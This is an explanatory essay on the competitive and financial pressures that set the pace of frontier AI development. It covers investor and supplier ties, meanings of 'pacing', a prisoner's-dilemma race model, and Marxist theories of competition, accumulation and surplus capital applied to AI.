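# Why AI companies speed up or slow down: competition, investment and the incentives behind the pace of development

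## Who sets the pace of AI development, and what pace means

The pace of AI development is the speed at which companies make artificial intelligence systems more capable and put them to use. Governments, universities and chip factories have some influence on it, but most of the decisions are made by a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable yet built. Some people want development to go as fast as possible because it may bring new medicines and economic growth. Others fear that companies will lose control of systems they have not had time to understand. How fast a company moves depends partly on its own judgment and partly on how its rivals, investors and customers would react if it changed speed.

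### The companies and their money

In late 2026, the leading AI developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini, made by its laboratory Google DeepMind). Meta, which owns Facebook, and SpaceX, which runs Elon Musk's AI business, also train large models. Chinese laboratories follow, mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Google and Meta can pay for much of their research out of older businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside money, and the sums have grown quickly. Anthropic's first institutional funding round, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in 2021, raised $124 million. According to KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, later backers included venture capital firms, the fund manager Fidelity and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and one recent round raised $65 billion. *OpenAI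 files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially in early June 2026 to sell shares on the stock market, while SpaceX prepared its own listing. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027.

Anthropic's largest outside owners are also its suppliers. They are cloud companies, which rent out the compute (chips, data centers and electricity) needed to train and run models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses buy Claude on the same account as their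 other computing. Anthropic told investors that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

OpenAI's position is similar. In February 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Microsoft had invested in at least four earlier rounds, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Rivals also equip one another. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) noted in October that Google sells its own AI chips to OpenAI. Anthropic rents data center capacity from Musk. A company in this industry can therefore profit when a competitor speeds up, through rent or a rising share price.

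The buyers are individuals with subscriptions, software firms that build products on the models, governments, and businesses of every size. OpenAI counted more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and business sales have since driven most of its growth.

### Four things that "faster" can mean

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The word "pacing" caught on before people agreed on its meaning. The policy writer Anton Leicht complained in November that "no one knows what that means" (Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*). Much of the confusion goes away once one specifies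 which of at least four things is supposed to speed up or slow down.

Capability research is work to make models more capable, rather than to make them safer or serve customers. Its rate is reflected in how much a company's best internal model improves from month to month, whether or not anyone outside has seen it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses pace in this sense when it defines pacing as moderating when developers produce AIs above a specified level of capability.

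The pace of releases can differ from the pace of research. Before releasing a model, a company can spend months using it internally to help build the next one. Delaying the release protects outsiders from misuse of that model but does not necessarily slow research. It could even speed research up if the company gives researchers the chips that would have served customers.

Pace also depends on how long a company spends on testing and safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model named Astra to scale up testing, after early signs that the model was dangerously good at breaking into computer systems (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This work also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed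 to run the monitored models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "pacing" mostly in this sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that it means companies take adequate time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Finally, there is the construction of data centers, which counts as capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets rather than running costs). Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle together had $556.9 billion of capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Big Tech Spent $557BN. It Made $543BN* (2026). Because a data center takes a long time to build, spending today determines how much compute will exist a year or more from now, and a change of mind about research this month has little effect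 on that amount.

These four don't always change together. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrate this with made-up but plausible figures in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Their imaginary developer starts with 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. It then cuts research to 19% and raises the share for serving customers to 51%, with most of the remainder going to safety work and misuse filters. Research slows sharply, but the company owns as many chips as before and still has good reason to order more. Growth can also undo most of the cut. If the developer later triples its stock of chips and keeps research at 19%, research gets 57 chips for every 100 the developer originally owned, close to the 64 it began with.

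OpenAI's conduct that August was a milder case. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but it continued working on customer products (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It released Astra in early September, about a month after slowing it down (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026). Someone who watched only product launches would have seen hardly any slowdown.

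The distinction also matters for policy, because each kind of rule acts on a different quantity. Leicht distinguishes input limits, which restrict the resources going into research; safety gates, which hold up further development until a test is passed; and speed limits, which cap how much progress a company may make in a given period. A developer that tests quickly could satisfy a safety gate and still advance very fast.

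### Where the pressure comes from

A frontier AI developer faces pressure from its rivals, owners, lenders and customers, but only some of that pressure is to move faster.

Competition pushes AI companies to move faster. A company that delays a better model may lose business, and perhaps staff, to one that does not, and Amodei warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". But companies also copy each other's precautions. When Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same that day. No developer wants to be the only one to refuse. When one company slows down, its rivals also have less reason to hurry.

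Shareholders who paid a price based on years of expected growth will want that growth. Cloud and chip companies that invest in AI developers have a further interest, since a faster developer buys more from them. They influence developers more through contracts than through votes, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no voting rights. A shortage of money can also slow development. In October the credit rating firm S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative because of Meta's AI spending, which means it may downgrade the company's debt. A downgrade would tend to make borrowing more expensive. In the same month, Hof (2026) reported in *AI safety and financing worries multiply* that the chiefs of Intel and Broadcom said capital was becoming a constraint on AI's expansion as interest rates rose. This constraint slows construction first. It doesn't necessarily improve safety, since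 a developer short of cash might well cut testing before research.

Customers reward better models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had a slow first half of 2026 and that growth picked up after it launched a new model in June, which gives it a strong incentive to launch another. But businesses that use AI for their accounts or software have reason to care whether it is reliable, and buyers who wait for proof of reliability give developers a reason to produce it. Serving customers also takes chips that could be used to train the next model. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested moving some of his company's compute from research to serving users. Leicht remarks that cynics would find this convenient for Meta because they think it is better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs. Still, heavy demand could in principle slow research while revenue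 rises.

### Why two companies might race when neither wants to

Rivalry is the hardest of these pressures to understand, because each company's best move depends on what the other does. Suppose that companies A and B each choose once between racing and pacing. Racing means developing as fast as possible whatever the risk, and pacing means advancing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The numbers in this example are invented and represent billions of dollars.

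The market is worth 10. If both companies race or neither does, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 8 and its rival gets 2. Each company that races also creates some risk of an accident, and the expected loss from that risk is 2 for the company itself, 2 for its rival and 4 for everybody else. So if A races alone, A gets 8 − 2 = 6 and B gets 2 − 2 = 0. If both race, each gets 5 − 2 − 2 = 1.

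| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 5, B 5, everyone else 0 | A 0, B 6, everyone else −4 |
| **A races** | A 6, B 0, everyone else −4 | A 1, B 1, everyone else −8 |

If B paces, A earns 5 by pacing and 6 by racing. If B races, A earns 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A earns 1 more by racing in either case, so A races, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, though each would have earned 5 if both had paced.

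Both companies racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing only its own choice. Both pacing is not an equilibrium, because either company could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by racing instead. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

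The problem arises from an externality, which is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. When A races, it causes 8 of expected damage but bears only 2 of that itself. Racing also wins it 3 of extra market, so it comes out ahead by 1. The other 6 of damage don't enter A's calculation, so doubling the harm to the public would give neither company a reason to behave differently. If a racing company did 4 of harm to itself instead of 2, racing would be worse by 1 whatever the rival did, and both companies would pace without any agreement. In this example, a self-interested company's restraint depends on how much of the harm would fall on the company, not on the total.

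Whether the public should want the two companies to slow down together depends on the figures for everyone else. In most industries competition is good for outsiders, who get better and cheaper products. Suppose AI were like that, and each racing company brought everyone else a net gain of 5 instead of the loss of 4 in the table. Both racing would then be worth 12 to society (1 + 1 + 10), against 10 for both pacing, and a pact to pace would be an ordinary cartel, in which the companies gain at the public's expense. With the original figures, the same pact spares the public a loss of 8. A and B would want the pact in either case, because it raises each of them from 1 to 5, so their support for it isn't evidence of whether it would help or harm the public.

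In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) found it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake. He also quoted the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. Bloomberg had already reported in June, in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), that Anthropic floated the idea of a slowdown only days after filing to go public, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing".

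By October 9, Anthropic had announced a new small model and cut prices by 90% to match one of OpenAI's, according to Rike and Buchanan's *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (2026). By the end of October, Google had launched its second frontier model in a month, OpenAI had released another model, and Broadcom had arranged $63 billion in financing for Anthropic to buy Broadcom's chips.

A company in A's position would sincerely ask B to slow down with it and would keep racing until B did, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy. A company that only wanted a cartel, or good publicity before a share sale, would say and do the same things. The open questions are how to tell a sincere company from the others, and how the payoffs would have to change before one of the companies slowed down.

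## Why competition forces companies to reinvest: Marx's account

A company's sincerity may matter less to its pace than one would expect. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx argued that competition makes the owners of firms keep investing in better methods of production, whatever they personally want. He had cotton mills and potteries in mind, but several recent writers apply the argument to AI. Unlike in the example of companies A and B, where each company chose only once, in Marx's account failing to improve costs a firm more over time, because every improvement that spreads through an industry lowers the price at which the remaining firms have to sell.

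### The worked example

Marx measures the value of a product by the labor time that society normally needs to make it, including the labor that went into its materials and tools. Workers add more value in a day than their employer pays them in wages. The difference is surplus value, which Marx regards as the source of profit.

Marx's example uses old British money, in which a shilling is twelve pence. An hour of labor adds sixpence of value, so a twelve-hour day adds six shillings. The worker is paid five shillings a day, which leaves the owner one. With ordinary methods, a worker makes 12 articles a day, and each uses up sixpence worth of materials and equipment. Labor adds another sixpence, so each article is worth a shilling.

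Then one owner finds a way to make 24 articles a day. Each still uses sixpence of materials, but the same six shillings of new value is now spread over twice as many articles, or threepence each. Marx calls the resulting ninepence the article's individual value. Its social value is still a shilling, because most producers work the old way. To find buyers for twice as many articles, the owner undercuts his rivals and sells at tenpence, a penny above the individual value.

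Twenty-four articles sold at tenpence each bring in 20 shillings. Materials cost 12 shillings and wages 5, which leaves the owner 3 shillings, up from 1.

Rivals that keep the old method can lose money, as we can calculate from Marx's figures, though he does not do so himself. A firm that still makes 12 articles a day and has to match the price of tenpence takes in 10 shillings against costs of 11. Its daily profit of one shilling becomes a loss of one shilling, even though its own production has not changed. It can stop losing money by adopting the new method. Once most firms have done so, the social value of each article falls to ninepence and the first owner's extra profit disappears.

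| | Price of an article | Daily surplus, new method | Daily surplus, old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the new method | 12 pence | – | 1 shilling |
| One owner has it | 10 pence | 3 shillings | −1 shilling |
| Nearly everyone has it | 9 pence | 1 shilling | −2 shillings |

The owners still make a shilling a day, as they did at the start, but they now need more capital to make it. Daily spending on materials and wages has risen from 11 shillings to 17, not counting the price of any new machines. An owner who spent all his past surplus on himself can't pay for the change. On this argument, an owner must reinvest profit as capital, which Marx calls accumulation, just to stay in business.

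Owners as a class can still gain, because wages can fall too if the cheaper goods are things workers need to live, such as shirts. In Marx's figures, a drop in the daily wage from five shillings to three raises the surplus from one shilling to three. But a shirtmaker who improves his methods does so for his own extra profit, and lower wages across the country are a by-product.

### Coercive laws and good intentions

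Marx calls the pressure on the slower firms a "coercive law of competition". In his chapter on the working day, he applies the same idea to hours of work. Factory owners as a group had a reason to limit hours, since overworked people die young and have to be replaced. But replacements kept arriving from Ireland and the farming districts, so the harm didn't fall on the owner who wore out his workers, which made it an externality in the terms used earlier. Marx writes that the result does not depend on the "good or ill will" of the individual owner.

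Some of Marx's best evidence is in a footnote. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit children's work. They said they deplored the existing conditions, but "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement". The same footnote describes an agreement that mill owners in Blackburn did keep. In 1871 they shortened their mills' hours by mutual consent for a fixed period because cotton had become expensive. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

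Applied to AI, Marx's account predicts that a chief executive who sincerely wants to slow down will have to keep pace for as long as her rivals don't slow down. Otherwise her company will lose the customers and capital that give her influence, and her investors may replace her before that happens. She can still ask for a rule that binds everyone, as the potters did. The website In Defence of Marxism argues that all business owners, whatever their personal morality, must join the "race to the bottom" or lose profits to someone else. Amodei, who runs one of the AI companies, used the same phrase. The prediction would fail if a frontier developer held back alone for years and kept its customers and its access to money.

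Marx thought restraint was possible but took compulsion, and he describes at length how Britain came to apply it. Parliament passed five labor laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and factory owners ignored them. After the Factory Act of 1833, some owners who obeyed it petitioned Parliament about unfair competition from those who did not. Later acts tightened the rules. Marx cites a factory inspector who reported that by the 1850s a Prussian factory hand worked at least ten hours a week more than an English one. Yet 1860 was the best year the English cotton trade had known. Britain's long lead in machinery must have helped, but the episode is evidence against the idea that a country that limits its own firms will always lose business to foreigners.

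### Concentration and centralization

Marx distinguishes two ways firms get bigger. Concentration is the growth of a firm that reinvests its profits, adding to its own capital. It is slow, and it can happen in every firm at once. Centralization is the gathering of existing capital into fewer hands, through takeovers, bankruptcies and the pooling of many people's money in one company. Suppose ten firms each have 10 in capital and reinvest 1 in profit. They now have 11 each, or 110 in all, which is concentration. If one firm then buys another, it has 22 and the total is still 110, which is centralization.

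Both processes follow from the worked example. Large firms can usually produce more cheaply, so they tend to win price wars, and newcomers need more money to compete. Borrowing and share sales greatly speed this up. Marx remarks that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for a few individual owners to save enough to build one. He also argues, in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, that a falling rate of profit hastens centralization. The next section covers that argument alongside theories of surplus capital.

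The railway example fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than the example of the owner who saves his shillings. Anthropic's funding rounds brought in far more than a young company could have set aside from its own earnings. Much of the apparent reinvestment in AI is therefore investment of other companies' profits, including Amazon's and Google's. This has not so far reduced the industry to a single firm. Outside money can pay for new rivals as well as enlarge established developers.

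In *The AI arms race*, a 2025 article in the British journal International Socialism, Anne Alexander finds concentration and centralization all along the AI supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had 64% of its market in 2024 and a near monopoly on the most advanced chips. Nvidia, which designs chips for TSMC to make, had an estimated 90% of the market for AI chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, at a reported $370 million each. In data centers, supercomputers with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2025 Musk's Colossus had 200,000.

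These figures show that a few firms dominate, but not that they came to dominate in the way Marx describes. Alexander attributes several of the near monopolies to closely guarded technical knowledge. A firm with a secret that nobody can copy differs from the owner in the worked example, whose advantage lasts only until the others catch up.

### AI as the new method

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by the Canadian media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford with Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, is the fullest attempt to apply Marx to AI. The title comes from a line in Marx about an inhuman power that rules over everything. Dyer-Witheford told Brian Justie in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism* that this power is the market, which turns technologies into instruments of profit. He said that "giant oligopolistic corporations" were directing AI development almost entirely, with some help from governments that wanted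 AI for national security. Steinhoff suggests that AI may become a "general condition of production", something a business can't operate without, as steam engines and railways were in the nineteenth century.

If Marx is right, competition affects AI companies in two ways. They compete with each other, and they sell the new method that other businesses need in order to compete. Suppose one accounting firm uses AI to halve its costs and lowers its fees. The other firms have to buy AI too, and once they all have it, fees settle at a lower level and none of the firms is much better off. The AI company has gained a whole industry of customers, so its sales can keep growing even if the businesses that use its products never earn a lasting extra profit from them.

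Alexander sees rivalry between states as part of the same process. She describes a January 2025 letter to Donald Trump in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, urged the US government to spend more on AI than China does. Companies want money and protection from the state, which relies on them for weapons and growth. Marx's example doesn't involve rivalry between states, but it matters for AI because a government competing with another may refuse to impose the kind of limit that the potters asked for.

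### The argument without the labor theory of value

Most economists today reject the labor theory of value, the doctrine that labor time determines what products are worth. The argument about competition doesn't depend on that theory, or on any other account of where profit ultimately comes from. An article costs 11 pence to make by the old method (6 for materials and 5 for wages) and 8½ pence by the new one. At any price between the two, the owner with the new method makes a profit and those still using the old method lose money.

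The labor theory does affect where the price settles. In Marx's example it settles at ninepence, and an owner makes 1 shilling on a daily outlay of 17 shillings, a return of about 6%, down from 9% before the change. An economist who rejects the labor theory might expect owners to move their money elsewhere until the return was back at 9%, which would put the price at about 9¼ pence. A firm that kept the old method would lose money at either price.

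The labor theory is indispensable for understanding what automation does to capitalism as a whole. Branko Milanović explains why in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, an essay that also appeared in Jacobin as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. Marx's rate of profit is s/(c+v), where s is surplus value, c is capital spent on machines and materials, and v is capital spent on wages. If AI does nearly all the work, v is tiny. Since only labor creates surplus value, s is tiny too, however hard employers push the few remaining workers. Although each firm automates to raise its own profit, the combined effect is that the rate of profit falls to almost nothing and firms have no reason to invest.

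This doesn't follow without the premise about labor. The owner of scarce chips or of a model that nobody else has could keep earning a large income with hardly any employees. Even *Inhuman Power* questions the premise. Marx called machines "dead labor" that living workers have to set in motion, and Dyer-Witheford told Justie that AI may erase the border between the two. So one can accept that competition forces firms to keep up and still reject the forecast that capitalism will automate itself out of existence.

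A weaker point in the argument, to my mind a neglected one in this literature, would be its treatment of copying.

If rivals can copy a new method quickly, being first isn't worth much. Suppose a method costs 100 shillings to develop and brings in 2 extra shillings a day until rivals copy it. If copying takes a year, the inventor earns 730 shillings and comes out well ahead. If it takes a month, he earns about 60 and would have done better to let someone else invent it. He would still have to adopt the method once it existed, but nobody would be in a hurry to develop it.

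Something similar happened in AI in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched or beat one of OpenAI's on test scores at far lower cost, and published the model and its code. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, as Alexander recounts, because investors thought that developers might need fewer chips. Yet in February Amazon announced plans to spend around $100 billion that year. Companies that spend this much presumably expect more than a brief cost advantage. They may be counting on customers who stay, or on a lead that grows because AI helps to build the next AI. Either would give companies a stronger reason to hurry than the penny an article in Marx's example, which includes neither.

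### Why companies under the same pressure differ

If competition left owners no choice, all frontier developers would behave alike. Marx's account explains well why they all buy enormous numbers of chips. It explains less well why OpenAI held Astra back for a time, or why Zuckerberg has considered shifting compute away from research.

In Marx's own example, some owners have a choice. The owner who makes 3 shillings a day could give up 2 of them, by shortening hours for instance, and still earn as much as he did before, while a rival who is losing a shilling a day has nothing to give up. This suggests that a company with a clear lead can exercise some restraint, at least until the others catch up. The Blackburn mills also had different options, since those that both spun and wove could profit from an agreement that hurt the rest. In AI, Google and Meta can cover losses from their older businesses,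 and Anthropic and OpenAI can run at a loss for as long as investors believe in them. A loss that would have closed a pottery within months might take years to change what one of these companies does.

Marx partly allows for this when he distinguishes capital's "general and necessary tendencies" from the forms in which they appear. But a tendency with no time limit is hard to test, because a defender of the theory can always say that a company that holds back has not suffered for it yet. A delay of several months may be very useful for safety work, and we can't tell from the theory whether competition will allow one. The models of races discussed later are attempts to quantify this.

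### Would another system race less?

In a cover story on AI for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely described the conflict over the technology as "capitalism versus humanity". A critic objected in an online discussion that other systems race too. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. The critic argued that it was no more careful either, citing Chernobyl and the anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The critic added that China's government sets many of the AI industry's priorities and directs or provides part of the investment, for reasons of security, control and economic growth that it would have without a market.

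Another participant thought that capitalism does make AI advance faster. Progress depends on accumulating computing equipment, and under capitalism the people who accumulate it keep the returns. A planned economy could decide to spend 20% of its output on computers, but the officials in charge would gain little more from this than other citizens, so they would have less reason to push for it. The participant added that this could be a reason to praise capitalism or to rein it in, depending on whether one wants fast progress.

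Lovely conceded part of the objection. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build highly capable AI. But Lovely pointed out that the leading developers were all corporations. A company can raise its profits enormously by replacing workers, whereas a government also has to think about stability and popular support. He expected governments to be more willing to pay to reduce a risk that falls on everyone. The critic agreed that capitalism probably speeds up AI development, but thought the difference too small to make the economic system the right place to intervene.

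The Soviet example shows that a state can race without private owners, but the Soviet Union was racing against the United States, so we can't learn from it what a planned economy would do without a rival. A share of spending also measures effort, and is weak evidence of how fast the technology advanced. China is a mixed case, because Alibaba and ByteDance, which train some of its leading models, sell their services for profit. Alexander reports that the United States accounted for 45% of the world's data center electricity use and China for 25%. American restrictions on chip exports could explain some of that gap, so it is poor evidence about economic systems.

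Socialists disagree about what a change of owner would do. In 2026 Bernie Sanders proposed bringing the large AI laboratories under partial public ownership, and the writer Dustin Guastella defended the plan. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replied that AI is a weapon for cheapening labor and concentrating power, and that nationalizing it would not change that. Marx's argument about competition gives a separate reason for doubt. A partly public Anthropic that still had to compete with Google for customers would be under much the same pressure to keep up. Merging all the American developers into one government-run company would end the rivalry among them but not the rivalry with China, and the pace would then depend on what the government wanted AI for.

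## Surplus capital and the need for growing markets

Competition can explain why an AI company has to keep investing when its rivals do, but not why outside investors offer the industry so much money. The usual explanation is that they expect AI to be very profitable. Some economists, most of them Marxists, think the poor returns on other investments matter at least as much. They argue that rich countries suffer from overaccumulation, meaning that more capital exists than its owners can invest at the usual rate of profit, and that the owners are putting the excess into AI. If they are right, the pace of AI development depends partly on conditions in unrelated industries.

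Marx argued that good investments run out because the rate of profit falls as machinery replaces labor. Rosa Luxemburg, writing half a century later, thought the cause was a shortage of customers.

### Marx's falling rate of profit

Dividing the top and bottom of Marx's rate of profit, s/(c+v), by v gives an equivalent formula:

rate of profit = (s/v) / (1 + c/v)

Here s/v is the surplus that owners get for each pound they pay in wages, and c/v is the amount of machinery and materials that goes with each pound of wages. If s/v stays the same while c/v rises, the rate of profit falls. In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx imagines 100 workers who together earn £100 a week and produce £100 of surplus value, and then gives them more and more equipment:

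| Machines and materials (c) | c/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 0.5 | 66⅔% |
| £100 | 1 | 50% |
| £200 | 2 | 33⅓% |
| £300 | 3 | 25% |
| £400 | 4 | 20% |

Total profit can grow even as the rate of profit falls. In another of Marx's examples, a country's capital rises from 6 million to 18 million and its profit from 2 million to 3 million, so the rate halves. Someone with new money to invest would care most about the return on the added 12 million, which was only 1 million, or about 8%. In the extreme case, new capital adds no profit, as when a capital of 1,000 earns 100 and still earns 100 after growing to 1,500. Marx expected owners in this position to turn to speculation and to what *Capital Vol. III Part III* calls "frenzied ventures with new methods of production".

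Owners can resist the fall by getting more surplus from each worker. If s/v doubled in the last row of the table, the rate of profit would be 40% instead of 20%. But the 100 workers add £200 of value a week, including their own wages, so profit could not exceed £200 even if they worked for nothing. The rate of profit could therefore be at most 50% with £400 of equipment and materials, and at most 5% with £4,000.

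This argument is weak because it assumes that more machinery must cost more. Marx acknowledged that the industries that make machines also become more productive. A new data center may do ten times the calculations of an old one without costing ten times as much, in which case c/v need not rise.

### Okishio's reply

In *Technical changes and the rate of profit* (1961), the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio assumed that an individual owner adopts a new method only if it makes the product cheaper to make at current prices and wages. He proved that once such a method has spread and prices have settled, the general rate of profit is higher than before, provided real wages (what workers can buy with their pay) stay the same. The result doesn't apply to luxury goods that neither workers nor other industries need.

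A new production method can raise the rate of profit even if it increases spending on materials relative to wages. In an invented economy that produces only corn, farmers plant 50 tons of seed, pay their workers 30 tons and harvest 100. Their profit is 20 tons on an outlay of 80, or 25%. A new method produces the same harvest with 60 tons of seed and half as many workers, who are paid 15 tons at the old wage. Profit is now 25 tons on an outlay of 75, or 33⅓%. The ratio of seed to wages has risen from 1.7 to 4, but the rate of profit has also risen because farmers save 15 tons on wages and use only 10 more tons of seed.

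The rate of profit depends heavily on those wages. Under the old method, workers got 30 of the 50 tons left after replacing the seed, or 60%. If they keep that share under the new method, they get 24 of the remaining 40 tons, and farmers make 16 tons on an outlay of 84, or 19%. Returning to the old method wouldn't help a farmer, because at the new wage it would cost 98 tons to produce a harvest of 100. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) gives general conditions under which a cost-cutting method lowers the rate of profit while the division between wages and surplus stays constant.

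Long-lived equipment may be another exception. Earlier economists extended Okishio's theorem to it, but Lyu (2025) objects in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit* that they counted a normal profit on the machine as part of its cost, which Okishio did not. Suppose a machine costs 100, loses 10 of its value each year and saves 12 a year in wages. Firms that count only the lost value will buy it because it cuts their costs by 2 a year. But that is a return of about 2% on the 100 they spent. If the usual rate of profit is 15%, the average will fall as such machines spread.

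Lyu defends this definition of cost by pointing to Marx and to accounting standards. But accounting standards govern how companies report costs, and a company that insisted on earning 15% would not buy the machine. A company afraid of losing its market might buy it anyway. Marx wrote that established owners would use extra capital "even at a momentary loss" so that their competitors' capital would sit idle instead of their own. Mechanization alone is therefore not enough to show that profits must fall. One would also have to show that wages have kept up or that firms are knowingly accepting poor returns.

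### Who buys the growing output?

A firm can profit from a production method only if it can sell the product. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Luxemburg, a Polish-born socialist, asked who buys the output of an economy that keeps growing. For example, a country might produce 100 worth of goods a year. Firms buy 50 to replace worn-out machines and used materials, and workers spend their wages of 30, which leaves a surplus of 20. The owners consume 10 and want to turn the other 10 into new capital, but they must first find a buyer for it. The workers have already spent their wages, and the owners are limiting their own consumption in order to invest.

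Luxemburg concluded that the buyers must come from outside capitalist society, and that capitalism therefore needs places it has not yet reached. English mills, for example, sold cotton cloth to peasants in Europe and India, and English industry sold materials for railways in America and Australia.

In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, the Russian revolutionary Bukharin (1925) replied that the owners can buy the last 10 from one another. If they spend 6 on more machines and 4 on hiring more workers, who then buy food and clothes, everything gets sold. The industries that make machines and those that make consumer goods have to grow in the right proportion, but they don't need outside buyers. Luxemburg had already considered this answer and found it absurd that owners would build machines only to build more machines. She compared this to a carousel in empty air. Bukharin pointed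 out that consumption grows too, since the new workers buy consumer goods.

He was right that investment can fill the gap, but nothing guarantees that it will. Kalecki (1968) argues in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* that capitalists' investment and their own consumption determine how much profit they can realize. If workers spend all their wages, total profit equals the sum of those two amounts, here 10 + 10 = 20. If nervous owners invest 4 instead of 10, total profit drops to 14, however much the workers could have produced. Each owner therefore depends on the others to keep investing. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) interprets Luxemburg as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption.

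When investors hold back, outside buyers can make up for the lost demand, and these buyers don't have to be peasants. *SHORT note on the supermultiplier* (2020) lists the outside markets Kalecki had in mind, exports and government spending, and adds consumer credit.

When a cloud company buys AI chips, its capital expenditure becomes the chip company's revenue, and much of that revenue becomes profit. Suppliers' high profits are therefore poor evidence that AI itself is paying off, because they would be just as high for a while even if the data centers turned out to be useless.

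### Absorbing the surplus, or postponing the problem

The American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy updated the problem in *Monopoly Capital* (1966). They defined the economic surplus as the difference between what a society produces and the cost of producing it. Large corporations keep improving their methods but avoid cutting prices, so the surplus tends to grow faster than its owners can spend or invest it. Stagnation follows unless something absorbs the rest. Advertising and marketing, which they called the sales effort, absorb a good deal of it by creating customers and using up money and labor.

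AI developers fit this picture poorly in one respect, because they cut prices to match one another. Nvidia, which has a near monopoly, fits it better. A corporation with market power may also gain by producing less, which is a motive for restraint discussed later.

The geographer David Harvey writes that capital "never solves its crisis tendencies, it merely moves them around" (quoted in Goodell Ugalde, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Economics*). He describes how owners can put the problem off by building in new places, as English investors did with railways, or by investing in projects that take a long time to build and pay back.

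A data center shows how investment can postpone the problem of surplus capital. During construction the owner buys steel, chips and labor but has nothing to sell, so the project adds to demand without adding to supply. Once it opens, the owner needs customers. If the project cost 100 and the equipment lasts five years, it must bring in about 26 a year above running costs to earn a 10% annual return. A railway that cost the same and lasted fifty years would need only about 10 a year. Because chips wear out or go out of date quickly, they postpone the problem for less time than Harvey's classic cases, though the buildings and power lines last longer than the chips.

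### Is AI an outlet for surplus capital?

Two works from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, an article in the journal tripleC, argues that the investment boom is mainly a response to a crisis of profitability. Goodell Ugalde reaches a similar conclusion in a report for the Centre for International and Defence Policy at Queen's University in Canada, though neither writer thinks the technology is worthless.

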